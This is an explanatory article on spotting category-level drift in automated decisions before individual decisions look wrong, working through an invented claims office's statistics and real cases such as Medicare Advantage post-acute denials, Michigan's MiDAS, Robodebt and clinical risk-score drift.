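# Detecting drift in categories of automated decisions before any single decision looks wrong

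## How a group of decisions can go wrong while each one looks right

Many organisations use software to make routine decisions in bulk, such as approving or denying insurance claims, escalating help-desk tickets or removing posts from online platforms. The software may be a scoring model, a language model (which reads and writes text) or an agent (a language model that uses other software to carry out tasks). Category-level drift is a lasting change in how often such a system reaches each outcome for one kind of case. For example, after someone updates the model or edits its instructions, an insurer's system might start to deny more home-care claims while treating every other kind of claim as before.

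Organisations usually check automated decisions by having a person read a sample of them. This check can miss drift in a category indefinitely, because the reader may find every decision reasonable. The change appears only when someone counts the outcomes in each category and compares them with earlier counts. Most of the methods for doing this come from statistical quality control, which engineers developed for factories in the 1920s.

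### A claims office with 10,000 decisions a day

The example throughout is an invented claims office whose system decides 10,000 claims a day. The system logs the time, case category and outcome of each decision, and the sequence of logged decisions is called the decision stream. A case category is a group of cases of one kind. The office has three: visits, equipment and home care. The outcome is approved, referred to a person, or denied.

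The case mix is the share of each category among the claims that arrive, usually 76% visits, 19% equipment and 5% home care. The decision mix, which is easily confused with it, is the share of each outcome among the decisions made, overall or within one category. For home care, the system usually approves 82% of claims, refers 10% and denies 8%. The baseline is the record of past decisions that defines these usual figures.

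One day the system starts denying 12% of home-care claims. The additional denials are all borderline claims, meaning that the office's written criteria would support more than one outcome. The system used to approve or refer these claims.

| Case category | Claims a day | Usual share denied | Usual denials a day | Denials a day after the drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 7,600 | 5% | 380 | 380 |
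| Equipment | 1,900 | 20% | 380 | 380 |
| Home care | 500 | 8% | 40 | 60 |
| All claims | 10,000 | 8.0% | 800 | 820 (8.2%) |

Home-care claimants now face half as many denials again. The office's overall denial rate has gone from 8.0% to 8.2%.

Whether 20 extra denials stand out depends on how much the daily count moves anyway. Even an unchanged system would not deny exactly 40 home-care claims every day, since different claims arrive. The standard deviation measures the typical distance between a day's count and the average. If the system decides n claims independently and denies each with probability p, the standard deviation of the number of denials is √(n × p × (1 − p)):

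- Home care: √(500 × 0.08 × 0.92) = √36.8, or about 6 denials.
- All claims: √(10,000 × 0.08 × 0.92) = √736, or about 27 denials.

(Calculating the total's standard deviation category by category gives 26.5, a difference too small to matter here.) The 20 extra denials are therefore 3.3 standard deviations for home care but only 0.7 for the total. The increase is harder to see in the total because visits and equipment add 760 denials a day, which fluctuate for reasons unrelated to home care.

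A common rule of thumb, the three-sigma limit, is to raise an alarm on any day when the count lies more than three standard deviations from its average. Sigma is the Greek letter statisticians use for the standard deviation. An alarm means that a monitored statistic has crossed its threshold, and it is a false alarm if only ordinary variation has occurred. For a bell-shaped distribution, false alarms above the upper limit occur about once in 740 days.

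The upper limit for home care is 40 + 3 × 6.07 = 58.2, so 59 denials in a day set off the alarm. After the drift, home care averages 60 denials a day. A little over half of all days cross the limit, and the first alarm comes after about 2 days on average. The limit for the total is 800 + 3 × 27.1 = 881.4, but the drift raises the average only to 820. A day therefore needs at least 62 denials more than the new average, about 2.2 standard deviations, to set off the alarm. That happens on roughly 1.25% of days, so the average wait is 1 / 0.0125 = 80 days. The time from the start of a drift to the first alarm is called the detection delay. The office issues about 40 extra denials before the home-care alarm and about 1,600 before the alarm on the total.

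These figures make both alarms look somewhat better than they are. The formula assumes independent decisions at a fixed rate, but real daily counts often vary more than this implies (overdispersion), for instance because a large provider sends its claims in batches. Control charts that add up small deviations over many days would shorten the 80-day wait, though the total would still be the noisier measure.

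### What a reviewer of single cases would see

Suppose the office also employs a reviewer who reads 50 decisions a day. The argument that this reviewer will miss the drift has four premises:

1. The reviewer draws the 50 at random from the day's 10,000, so any given decision has a 1 in 200 chance of coming up.
2. There are 20 extra denials a day. The reviewer therefore meets 20 × 1/200 = 0.1 of them a day, or one every ten days on average.
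3. Each extra denial concerns a borderline claim, and a careful person who reads the file can defend the denial.
4. The reviewer compares each file with the written criteria and does not compare it with how the system decided similar files last month.

The reviewer's error count therefore stays the same. In ten days, the reviewer reads about 41 denials instead of 40 and has no reason to mark the extra one as wrong.

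Enlarging the sample helps less than one might hope. With 500 files a day, the reviewer would see one extra denial daily and would pass it. Even if the office sent the reviewer only home-care denials, a third of which the system used to decide differently, nothing in any single file would show the change. Counting denials does not help much at the original sample size either. In 30 days of random draws, the reviewer would expect 6 home-care denials before the drift and 9 after it. The standard deviation of the first figure is about 2.4, so a rise of that size often happens by chance.

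The argument depends more on the premise that the denials are defensible. If the system had begun to deny claims that the criteria plainly cover, one such file in ten days might be enough to alert the reviewer, because a single clear error is a reason to look for others. Reading cases is a good way to detect that kind of failure, and counting can't replace it.

Trained reviewers disagree about borderline files. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes exercises at the insurer Humana. In each, seven reviewers judged the same request for admission to a long-term hospital. In May 2020, six of the seven voted to deny. In June, on another case, four voted to deny and three to approve. An auditor reviewing a file like the June one could hardly call either outcome an error. A system that switched from approving all such files to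 denying them, or the reverse, would therefore change many patients' care without making a decision that the auditor could fault.

### Denials of post-acute care in Medicare Advantage

The same staff report contains an unusually full record of a category changing while the total stayed the same. Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older people. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers run the coverage for a fixed payment per member. For many services they require prior authorization, meaning they must approve care before the patient receives it. In 2022 they received more than 46 million prior authorization requests and denied about 7.4%, wholly or in part.

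The majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, under Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, asked the three largest insurers (UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS) how many requests for post-acute care, the care that follows a hospital stay, they had received and denied. Companies did not have to report these figures to regulators. The figures cover skilled nursing facilities, inpatient rehabilitation facilities, and long-term acute care hospitals, which treat patients who remain critically ill for a long time. UnitedHealthcare's initial denial rates are below. The staff's text gives the rate for all requests in the first and last years.

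| Year | Skilled nursing | Rehabilitation | Long-term hospital | All post-acute care | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.4% | 43.6% | 53.7% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| 2020 | 4.1% | 41.8% | 50.9% | 10.9% | – |
| 2021 | 7.3% | 55.4% | 69.2% | 16.3% | – |
| 2022 | 12.6% | 71.4% | 83.7% | 22.7% | 7.6% |

The post-acute denial rate rose 2.6-fold while the overall denial rate rose by 0.3 percentage points. UnitedHealthcare handled about 327,000 post-acute requests in 2022, so it denied about 46,000 more than it would have at the 2019 rate. A change in the mix of post-acute cases does not explain the rise. Skilled nursing made up 84% of these requests in 2019 and 83% in 2022, and applying the 2022 denial rates to the 2019 mix still gives a post-acute denial rate of 22.6%.

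However, case mix may help explain why the overall denial rate stayed so flat. LeadingAge's *Analysis Senate Report on MA Plans Reveals Troubling Data*, written for an association of care providers with a stake in the dispute, reports that UnitedHealthcare's home-health requests rose from 19,283 in 2019 to 356,606 in 2022. The company had begun to require authorization for more home-health services, and its denial rate for home health was falling. Adding many requests that an insurer mostly approves pulls the overall denial rate down, even if the rate for nursing-home patients is rising.

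The increases at the other two insurers depend heavily on the measure and the starting year. CVS's post-acute denial rate rose only slightly, from 24.1% in 2019 to 25.9% in 2022, as calculated from the requests and rates in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' appendix. But CVS put 57.5% more post-acute requests through prior authorization, while enrollment grew by roughly 40%, and the number of denials rose from about 36,000 to about 61,000. Someone who watched only the rate would have missed most of that increase. Humana's denials for long-term hospitals rose by 54% measured from 2020 but by 7% measured from 2019, because Humana had suspended some of its requirements during the pandemic.

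Humana's combined rate is also misleading in the opposite direction. Between 2019 and 2020, its denial rate fell for all three types of facility, including from 7.1% to 4.5% for skilled nursing. Yet the combined rate barely changed, from 20.7% to 20.2% by the same arithmetic, because requests for skilled nursing, which Humana rarely denied, had dropped sharply. The staff call the change in the combined rate a slight increase, but their appendix does not support this.

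#### What part automation played

UnitedHealthcare was automating parts of its review during these years. In early 2021, a company committee considered a model that sorted requests into those software could approve at once and those people would review, according to internal minutes obtained by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Tests had produced "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate". According to the minutes, the rate rose because the original reviewers had missed evidence. The committee tentatively approved the model in May. The company was also moving its post-acute care to naviHealth, a sister company whose algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how much care a patient will need. The skilled nursing rate of 12.6% is from naviHealth's first full year in charge.

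All three insurers said that their automation could only approve requests and that people made every final denial. The staff concede that this may be true "as a technical matter", but they suspect that reviewers still felt pressure to follow the software. They note that in tests of the UnitedHealthcare model, clinicians using the model denied requests more often.

The denial rates don't show whether the software caused the rise, because four yearly figures are too coarse to line up with the launch of a model. Some of the timing also doesn't fit that explanation. UnitedHealthcare's skilled nursing denials had already tripled by 2020, before the committee saw the model and before naviHealth took over. Staff training can also raise denial rates, just as a new model can. Humana's rise in long-term hospital denials followed training sessions that stressed the cost of those hospitals, and the staff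 found no documents that showed whether predictive software contributed.

The requests may also have changed. The staff argue that they did not, or not enough. Medicare's admission criteria stayed much the same apart from temporary relaxations in the pandemic, and Medicare Advantage members resembled people in traditional Medicare in age and illness. This is reasonable evidence against a large change in need. But the second point compares two populations rather than requests from different years, and the relaxations covered most of the period in question, from March 2020 to May 2023.

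#### The insurers' reply

The companies rejected the report. In Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*, a UnitedHealthcare spokesperson objects that the staff ignored federal criteria "demanding greater scrutiny around post-acute care". Those criteria could explain a high denial rate, but they explain a rising one less well because they changed so little. CVS replied that many of the documents were outdated or drafts, and Humana called the report partisan and "laden with errors". None of the statements quoted in the article identifies an incorrect denial rate, and the rates came from the companies' own data.

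In their replies, CVS cited a perfect score in a government audit of compliance with the 2024 coverage rules, and Humana cited an audit with no findings on post-acute care. Audits would come back clean if the denials were right, but they could also come back clean if many denials concerned borderline patients, so these results do little to show which is the case. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations staff make a similar point about the criteria, which depend on judgments such as whether an illness is "complex enough" for hospital care. They recommended that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, collect data on denials by service category and set a year-to-year increase that would trigger a focused audit. CMS had earlier declined to require such data, saying the volume could be overwhelming, but in August 2024 it proposed to start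 collecting them.

#### Counts since the report

In June 2026, the inspector general of the US health department published two reviews of requests that 19 insurers decided in a single month, June 2024. The rates by insurer below come from HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026) and are shown beside the Senate staff's figures for 2022.

| Insurer | Rehabilitation, 2022 | Rehabilitation, June 2024 | Long-term hospital, 2022 | Long-term hospital, June 2024 |
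|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare / UnitedHealth Group | 71.4% | 66% | 83.7% | 71% |
| Humana | 51.3% | 54% | 61.4% | 72% |
| CVS | 48.1% | 51% | 72.5% | 80% |

UnitedHealth's rates were lower than in 2022 but well above those of 2019, while the other two companies' rates had risen. One month is weak evidence of a trend, and the two investigations may have counted slightly differently. The same caution applies to skilled nursing at Humana, for which the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care* compares a rate of 6.3% in 2022 with 13.5% in June 2024.

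The 19 insurers denied 12% of all skilled nursing requests, with company rates ranging from 0.4% to 23%, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). The American Hospital Association (AHA) notes that naviHealth processed half of these requests and denied 14% of them, while insurers denied 11% of the requests they decided themselves and other contractors denied 9%. Differences between patients might explain a gap of that size. Patients or their providers appealed 18% of the skilled nursing denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials appealed. The reversals bear on whether the decisions were wrong, which is a separate question from whether a denial rate has changed. The inspector general could not judge from the data how many denials were inappropriate. The office plans to examine a sample of case files next,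 according to TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests*.

Regulators still lack regular figures by category. *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, HHS OIG's review of long-term and rehabilitation hospitals, recommends that CMS regularly collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed, and OIG lists the recommendation as unimplemented, with an update due in December 2026. UnitedHealth reviewed how its insurance arm develops the medical policies that inform approvals and denials, and found minor issues. The review did not evaluate how the company applies those policies (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*).

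## Changed patterns, wrong decisions and harm

When an insurer's denial rate rises, the extra denials may be mistakes, but the insurer may also be receiving different requests or applying new rules. A steady rate is no easier to interpret, because a system can make the same mistakes every day. The word "drift" causes some of the confusion, because people who monitor software use it for several different changes.

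### Four changes called drift

The simplest change is in the case mix. For example, the claims office might receive more equipment claims because a supplier has started to advertise. The decision mix, or the share of each outcome, can also change, either overall or within one category (category-level drift).

The link between case and decision changes when the system would decide the same case differently, for example after a model update. The link between decision and truth changes when the right outcome for a certain kind of case changes, which researchers call concept drift. Suppose a new monitoring device lets some frail patients who used to need a nursing home live safely at home. Denying them home care used to be right but is now wrong, even if the system treats their cases as before.

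*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies on monitoring machine-learning models, defines three of these changes as changes in probabilities. It does not list a change in the link between case and decision, perhaps because a model gives the same answer to the same case until someone alters it. In the table, which adapts the review's notation, X is the content of the file, D is the decision and Y is the right decision.

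| What changes | In symbols | Name in machine learning | Visible without knowing the right answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case mix | P(X) | Feature drift | Yes, by counting the claims that arrive |
| Decision mix | P(D) | Prediction drift | Yes, by counting outcomes |
| Link between case and decision | P(D given X) | – | Yes, if the system decides the same files again |
| Link between decision and truth | P(Y given X) | Concept drift | No |

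Leest and colleagues note that feature drift and prediction drift may be harmless. Concept drift usually makes a model perform worse, and it is hard to detect without the right answers, which the claims office learns late and for few claims, mostly through appeals.

### Separating the case mix from the rates

The overall denial rate depends both on which claims arrive and on how often the system denies each category. To separate the two, let w be a category's share of all claims and r its denial rate, and let w′ and r′ be the same figures for a later period. The overall rate is the sum of w × r over all categories. Its change has two parts, where Σ means adding up over the categories:

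- Due to case mix: Σ (w′ − w) × (r + r′) / 2
- Due to rates: Σ (r′ − r) × (w + w′) / 2

The parts add up exactly to the total change because each uses the average of the earlier and later values. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this method in 1955. Using only the earlier values leaves a remainder that belongs to neither part.

The table applies the formula to three invented changes at the claims office.

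| | Baseline | More equipment claims | Opposite changes in rates | More equipment claims, all rates lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits denied | 380 of 7,600 | 360 of 7,200 | 360 of 7,600 | 342 of 7,200 |
| Equipment denied | 380 of 1,900 | 460 of 2,300 | 380 of 1,900 | 437 of 2,300 |
| Home care denied | 40 of 500 | 40 of 500 | 60 of 500 | 38 of 500 |
| Overall denial rate | 8.00% | 8.60% | 8.00% | 8.17% |
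| Change due to case mix | – | +0.60 points | 0 | +0.59 points |
| Change due to rates | – | 0 | 0 | −0.42 points |

If equipment claims rise to 2,300 a day and visits fall to 7,200, the overall denial rate rises from 8.0% to 8.6%, even though the rate within each category stays the same. Visits contribute (0.72 − 0.76) × 5% = −0.2 points and equipment contributes (0.23 − 0.19) × 20% = +0.8 points. The three-sigma alarm on the total goes off at 882 denials in a day. With an average of 860 denials a day, about one day in five reaches that number, so the first alarm comes after about 5 days on average. The real drift in home care took about 80 days to set off the same alarm.

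The total can also stay the same while the rates change. If the denial rate for home care rises to 12% and the rate for visits falls from 5% to about 4.74%, the office issues 20 more home-care denials and 20 fewer visit denials. The part due to rates is zero because the +0.2 points from home care and the −0.2 points from visits cancel out, so each category's contribution is worth checking as well as the sum. Leest and colleagues similarly point out that overall measures do not show failures confined to a small group of cases.

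In the last column of the table, each category's denial rate is one-twentieth lower than in the baseline, yet the overall rate is higher because so many more equipment claims arrive. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. It requires categories with different rates and a change in their shares large enough to outweigh the change in the rates. Humana's post-acute figures for 2019 and 2020 came close to it, since the denial rate fell for every type of facility while the combined rate hardly moved.

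Both figures in such a reversal are correct. A manager can use the rates within categories to check whether the system has become stricter, and the total, which has risen by 17 denials a day, to plan staffing for the appeals desk.

The same problem can occur within a category. Suppose that 80% of home-care claims are for a few hours of help a week, which the system denies 4% of the time, and 20% are for round-the-clock care, which it denies 24% of the time. The overall home-care denial rate is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 24% = 8%. If round-the-clock care grows to 40% of claims, the rate becomes 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 24% = 12%. The office saw the same rise after its system became stricter, but here the system has not changed. A changed rate within a category is therefore evidence of a change in how the system treats cases only if the cases in that category have stayed similar.

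### What a steady pattern leaves open

If every category's denial rate matches its baseline, the office can conclude that the decisions are sound only by assuming that the baseline decisions were right, that the system still denies the same kinds of claim within each category, and that the right answers have not changed. The counts don't directly support any of these assumptions.

The assumption about the kinds of claim can fail without changing the rates. If the system began to approve 20 home-care claims a day that the criteria exclude, and to deny 20 that the criteria cover, it would make 40 new errors a day and still deny 8%. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) describes how a recommendation model's accuracy can similarly hold steady while a protected group's outcomes get worse. Errors are generally harder to see when a system makes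 a few in each of many categories.

#### Systems that were wrong from the start

In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency switched to software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), that identified suspected fraud and imposed penalties. Until August 2015 the software decided many of these cases without staff involvement. The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the software had decided alone and 44% of the 22,589 that the software had passed to an investigator (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). The Associated Press (2017) reported a higher error rate, 93%, from an earlier stage, when the state had reviewed 22,427 cases.

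One cause was that employers reported wages by the quarter and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter, would appear to have earned $500 every week. Her truthful report of no wages would then look like a lie. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that this kind of averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals among cases with staff involvement that the agency had reviewed by May 2017.

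A reversal doesn't always mean that the claimant owed nothing. The agency reversed the averaging cases unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, which it had trouble getting, so some reversals may reflect missing evidence. In its final statement, the agency also said that most of the people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but without intending fraud. This is hard to reconcile with the 72% figure, though the two may describe different sets of cases. Either way, the agency could not support most of its fraud findings.

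Whether counting would have revealed the problem depends on the baseline. Fraud findings rose sharply after the switch to MiDAS, according to Michigan Public (2016), so a comparison with the years before 2013 would probably have led to an alarm early on. A baseline drawn from the first months of MiDAS would have included the faulty findings, and the same error rate afterwards would have looked usual. (A baseline that the office keeps updating can absorb a slow drift in much the same way.)

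Michigan's Auditor General found that, of the fraud findings that claimants appealed, only 8% were upheld. But claimants had just 30 days to appeal, and many never received notice of the finding. Appeals settled 4,955 cases from the period, about 7% of the total, and the other 62,784 cases had no appeal.

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake with annual income. It averaged a person's income over the financial year, compared the result with the income the person had reported while receiving benefits, and treated the difference as a sign of overpayment. Peter Whiteford of the Australian National University found in government data that almost nobody with an income had completely stable earnings. A Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the legal rules for calculating income (summarised in APRA, 2024).

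In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2021), the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaged tax data. It had asserted at least A$1.763 billion of these debts against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. These figures count unlawful debts, unlike Michigan's, which count reversals. Some people may have been overpaid benefits, but averaging couldn't establish that. The government reduced all the averaged debts to zero in 2020. In June 2026 the court approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, and The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

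Counting outcomes from the launch onwards would have been a poor test of either method, because each agency could have applied its averaging the same way every day, with steady results, and been wrong throughout.

#### When the world changes and the model does not

The University of Pennsylvania's health system uses a model to predict which cancer outpatients are likely to die within 180 days. If the predicted risk is at least 10%, the system prompts the doctor to consider a conversation about the patient's wishes for care. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used records of 237,336 appointments to compare 2019 and early 2020 with June to December 2020. Before the pandemic, the model flagged 58.8% of the patients who died within 180 days. In the later period it flagged 42.3%. The overall death rate and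 the patients' ages and other illnesses were similar in both periods.

The likely reason is that patients were having fewer laboratory tests. Appointments without a recent test rose from 17.7% to 24.1% of the total. The model gave these appointments an average risk of 1.5%, compared with 14.0% for those with one. Before the pandemic, a missing test was probably a sign that a patient was doing fairly well. During the pandemic, sick patients might also have skipped tests to avoid the hospital. The inputs had changed, and if sick patients were skipping tests, the link between a missing test and a patient's risk had changed too, which is concept drift.

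The average predicted risk fell by 2.2 percentage points, from 13.2% to 11.0%, and the mix-and-rate method gives a rough estimate of how much of that fall came from missing tests. With the later period's average risks held fixed, the rise in appointments without a test lowers the average by about 0.8 points, only about a third of the fall. Scores must also have fallen for other reasons, and Parikh and colleagues suggest the growth of telemedicine as one possibility.

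The share of appointments that the model flagged did fall, however, from 35.0% to 28.2%, which someone counting the prompts could have noticed. The count alone would not have shown whether the model was missing sick patients or fewer patients were sick. A general accuracy check might not have shown it either. According to the summary of the published version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), the model's overall ability to separate patients who died from those who survived did not markedly decline, but fewer of the patients who died had scores above the 10% threshold.

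According to KFF Health News' *Health care AI, intended to save money*, Parikh said the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation with a patient who needed one. The article also reports that the model became seven percentage points worse at predicting deaths, but that number seems to be the fall in the share of appointments flagged. The share of dying patients whom the model identified fell by 16.5 points.

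A risk score at the US Veterans Health Administration is a clearer example of a steady pattern. The score ranks more than 5 million veterans by their risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days, and several offices treat the top 10% as high-risk. The flagged share therefore cannot change much, whatever happens to the patients. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores for past years and compared them with the patients' outcomes. The share flagged was 9.99% in both 2016 and 2020, but the proportion of flagged veterans who were hospitalised or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The researchers estimate that this fall amounted to 18,288 additional false positives.

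Most of this decline seems to have come from hospitalisation or death becoming less common among all the veterans. The rate fell from 3.76% to 2.97%, or by about a fifth, and the share of flagged veterans who had one of these outcomes also fell by about a fifth. The score identified about 48% of the affected veterans in both years, so it ranked people about as well as before, but a tenth of the veterans was too large a group to flag once fewer of them were at risk. The paper names changes in the score's inputs as contributors to the drift, but retraining the model without those inputs did not reduce it.

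### How decisions change the cases that arrive

The system's own decisions can also change which cases arrive. Suppose the office starts to deny 12% of home-care claims, and care agencies gradually learn which borderline claims it rejects. If they stop sending 22 of those claims a day, the office receives 478 home-care claims and denies 38 of them, or 7.9%, slightly below the old rate of 8%. The system is still as strict as it was when it denied 12%, and the people whose claims are no longer sent get no decision.

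The only remaining sign is in the case mix, where home care has fallen from 5.0% of all claims to 4.8%. This drop is easy to miss because the number of claims arriving each day also varies. If claims arrive independently, the standard deviation around a daily average of 500 is √500, or about 22, so the drop is no larger than a typical daily fluctuation. The office would have to compare several weeks of arrivals to detect it.

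Feedback can also push the rate in the other direction. If claimants resubmit denied claims and the system denies them again, each borderline claim adds two denials to the count. The denial rate then rises by more than the number of people affected would suggest. Counting people as well as claims would show this.

The speed of the feedback matters for monitoring. An alarm within a few days would catch the stricter treatment before the care agencies had adapted. A quarterly report might miss it, because the new figure of 7.9% is so close to the old 8%.

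### Changes that are not errors

Inferring wrong decisions from a changed pattern also requires assumptions about the baseline, the cases and the right answers. A new law can alter the right answers. Suppose that from 1 July the law no longer covers home care provided by a relative in the same household. The office updates the system, and the home-care denial rate rises from 8% to 12%. The alarm sounds after about two days, just as it did for the unexplained drift, but the 20 extra denials a day are correct. A steady rate would be worrying here, because it would suggest that the system was still approving claims that the law now excludes.

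If a legitimate policy change explains the rise, the rise should start when the change took effect and be limited to the claims it covers. In this example, the denial rate should jump on 1 July, and the extra denials should involve relatives in the same household. A rise that began in May or spread to equipment claims would need another explanation.

Correcting an old error makes the baseline misleading, because the baseline includes that error. For example, a system might never have read the second page of a medical certificate and so have wrongly denied 20 home-care claims a day. Once the office fixes the fault, denials fall from 40 a day to 20. The lower three-sigma limit is 40 − 3 × 6.07 = 21.8, so an alarm sounds on nearly two days in three, even though the system has become more accurate.

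Corrections can also raise a denial rate, or at least an organisation may say so, as the UnitedHealthcare committee did about the tests of its model. That explanation may be right, but an overly strict new process would produce the same rise. The company would need to audit a sample of the cases to find out which had happened. Re-deciding a frozen case set would show whether the system had changed, but not whether it had improved.

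Innocent and harmful causes can produce the same alarm. Leest and colleagues give the example of a website where visits from younger users suddenly drop in the data that a model uses. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers might have temporarily skewed the traffic, which requires no action. A competitor's sale might have changed how younger users behave, and the model would need retraining. Or a change in the data format might have corrupted the records, which an engineer would have to repair.

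A rise in the denial rate implies errors if each file has a single right answer, the baseline decisions were right, the claims are alike and the criteria have not changed. For home care, going from 40 correct denials a day to 60 would then mean at least 20 wrong ones. But the extra denials in the original example were all borderline and may not have had a single right answer, so an auditor might not find any wrong decisions among them.

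People can still come to harm. A person who applied in March might have received home care while someone with the same needs who applied in April did not, though nobody at the office had decided to change the rules. Twenty extra denials a day add up to about 600 in a 30-day month.

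## Choosing the categories and the baseline

The claims office can count its home-care denials because its log records the case category of every decision. If the log held only times and outcomes, the office could calculate an overall denial rate of 8.2% but would have to go back to the files to find which category the extra denials were in.

### What to log

CMS has published a detailed example of such a log. *Service Level Data Collection for Initial Determinations and Appeals* (Mulcahy, 2025), a memo to Medicare Advantage insurers, lists the fields they will have to report for each decision, including the service and diagnosis codes, the provider, the dates of the request and the decision, the outcome, the main reason for a denial, and whether an outside vendor took part. CMS planned to test the collection with volunteers in 2026 and extend it to all plans in 2027.

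The outcome field has one code for denials and another for dismissals, such as when someone withdraws a request. If dismissals had no code of their own, an insurer that started dismissing requests it used to deny would seem to have become more generous.

The figures for January to March are due on 25 May. If the claims office relied on a report like this, a drift that began on 1 January could add about 2,900 denials before the regulator saw any figures. The memo also has no field for software version, so an analyst who found a rise could not check whether it began with an update.

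Besides the time, case category and outcome, the office should log:

- the reason for the decision, as a code from a fixed list
- the version of the model, its instructions and any cut-off scores
- who or what assigned the case category, including the version if a model did it
- an identifier for the claimant, so that the office can count people as well as claims
- the file as the system received it, so that someone can sort it or decide it again

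If someone moves a claim to another category, the log should keep both labels, because overwriting the old one would change the baseline without any record.

### Ways to divide the decisions

Each way of dividing the decisions can reveal a drift that the others hide.

| Divide by | Example of a drift it reveals | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of case | Stricter treatment of home care | The cases within a category can change |
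| Outcome | More referrals and fewer approvals, with denials unchanged | Rare outcomes have small counts |
| Reason code | More denials for lack of medical need and fewer for missing papers | The stated reason may not be the real one |
| Affected group | More denials in one district or age group | Groups are small and the data may be sensitive |
| System version | A jump in denials after an update | Versions may receive different cases |

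Suppose the system usually denies 30 home-care claims a day for lack of medical need and 10 for missing paperwork. If these figures swapped, the denial rate would still be 8%, but claimants would be denied for different reasons. Reason codes written by a language model need some caution, because the reason it gives may not be what determined the outcome.

An office can compare two versions more reliably if it assigns claims to them at random during the same weeks, because any seasonal change then affects both equally.

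Categories soon become tiny when the divisions are combined. Three kinds of case, 25 districts and five age groups make 375 combinations, each averaging 27 decisions a day. Each extra category also adds a chance of a false alarm, which the thresholds have to allow for.

### How many decisions a change requires

The power of a test is the probability that it raises an alarm when a change of a given size has happened. With 90% power, the test misses such a change one time in ten. Power increases with the number of decisions and the size of the change, and decreases if the office sets a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms.

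NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives a formula for the number of decisions needed to detect a rise in a proportion from p₀ to p₁:

n = ((a × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀)) + b × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

The numbers a and b come from the bell curve. For a false-alarm probability of 0.001, counting only rises, a is 3.09, and for 90% power, b is 1.28. The term with a sets the threshold far enough above the old rate to make false alarms rare, and the term with b puts the new rate far enough above the threshold to make misses rare.

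| Rise in denial rate | Decisions needed | Home care, 500 a day | Category with 20 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% to 12% | 980 | 2 days | 49 days |
| 8% to 10% | 3,740 | 7.5 days | 187 days |
| 8% to 9% | 14,500 | 29 days | 2 years |

Over two days, the system denies an average of 80 of the 1,000 home-care claims, with a standard deviation of 8.6, so the alarm goes off at 107 denials. After the denial rate rises to 12%, the average is 120, the standard deviation is 10.3, and about 90% of two-day counts reach 107. After the same rise, only a little over half of one-day counts reach the one-day alarm threshold.

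The number of decisions needed grows roughly with the square of the precision required, so detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many. No sample size is therefore enough to detect every drift, as Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) point out in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*. An office has to decide which changes are small enough to miss.

The figures in the table are minimums. NIST's correction for counts being whole numbers adds 25 decisions for the rise to 12% and 100 for the rise to 9%. If the counts are overdispersed, with twice the variance the formula assumes, the office needs twice as many decisions. The formula also treats the old rate as known exactly. An estimate from four weeks of home-care claims has a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, which makes little difference. For a category with 20 decisions a day, the standard deviation is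 1.1 points, and the office would need a much longer baseline.

### Broad and narrow categories

Suppose the 500 home-care claims come from 25 districts, 20 from each. If the denial rate rises from 8% to 12% everywhere, the office needs two days of claims to detect the rise in home care as a whole and 49 days to detect it in any one district.

If the rise happens in only one district, monitoring that district separately detects it sooner, still in 49 days. The overall home-care rate rises only from 8% to 8.16%, and detecting so small a change takes about 550,000 decisions, or three years. Choosing the wrong width therefore makes detection take more than 20 times as long in either case. Offices rarely know in advance how far a drift will spread, so it makes sense to watch a few broad categories alongside the narrow ones that matter most. Yet in the literature that Naveed and colleagues reviewed,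 methods for detecting problems in subgroups received less attention than simple thresholds.

Pooling small categories gives the office more decisions per test, but it works only if the pooled categories drift together. It might be sensible to group districts that use the same care agency, but grouping the ten smallest districts because they are small would probably dilute any drift.

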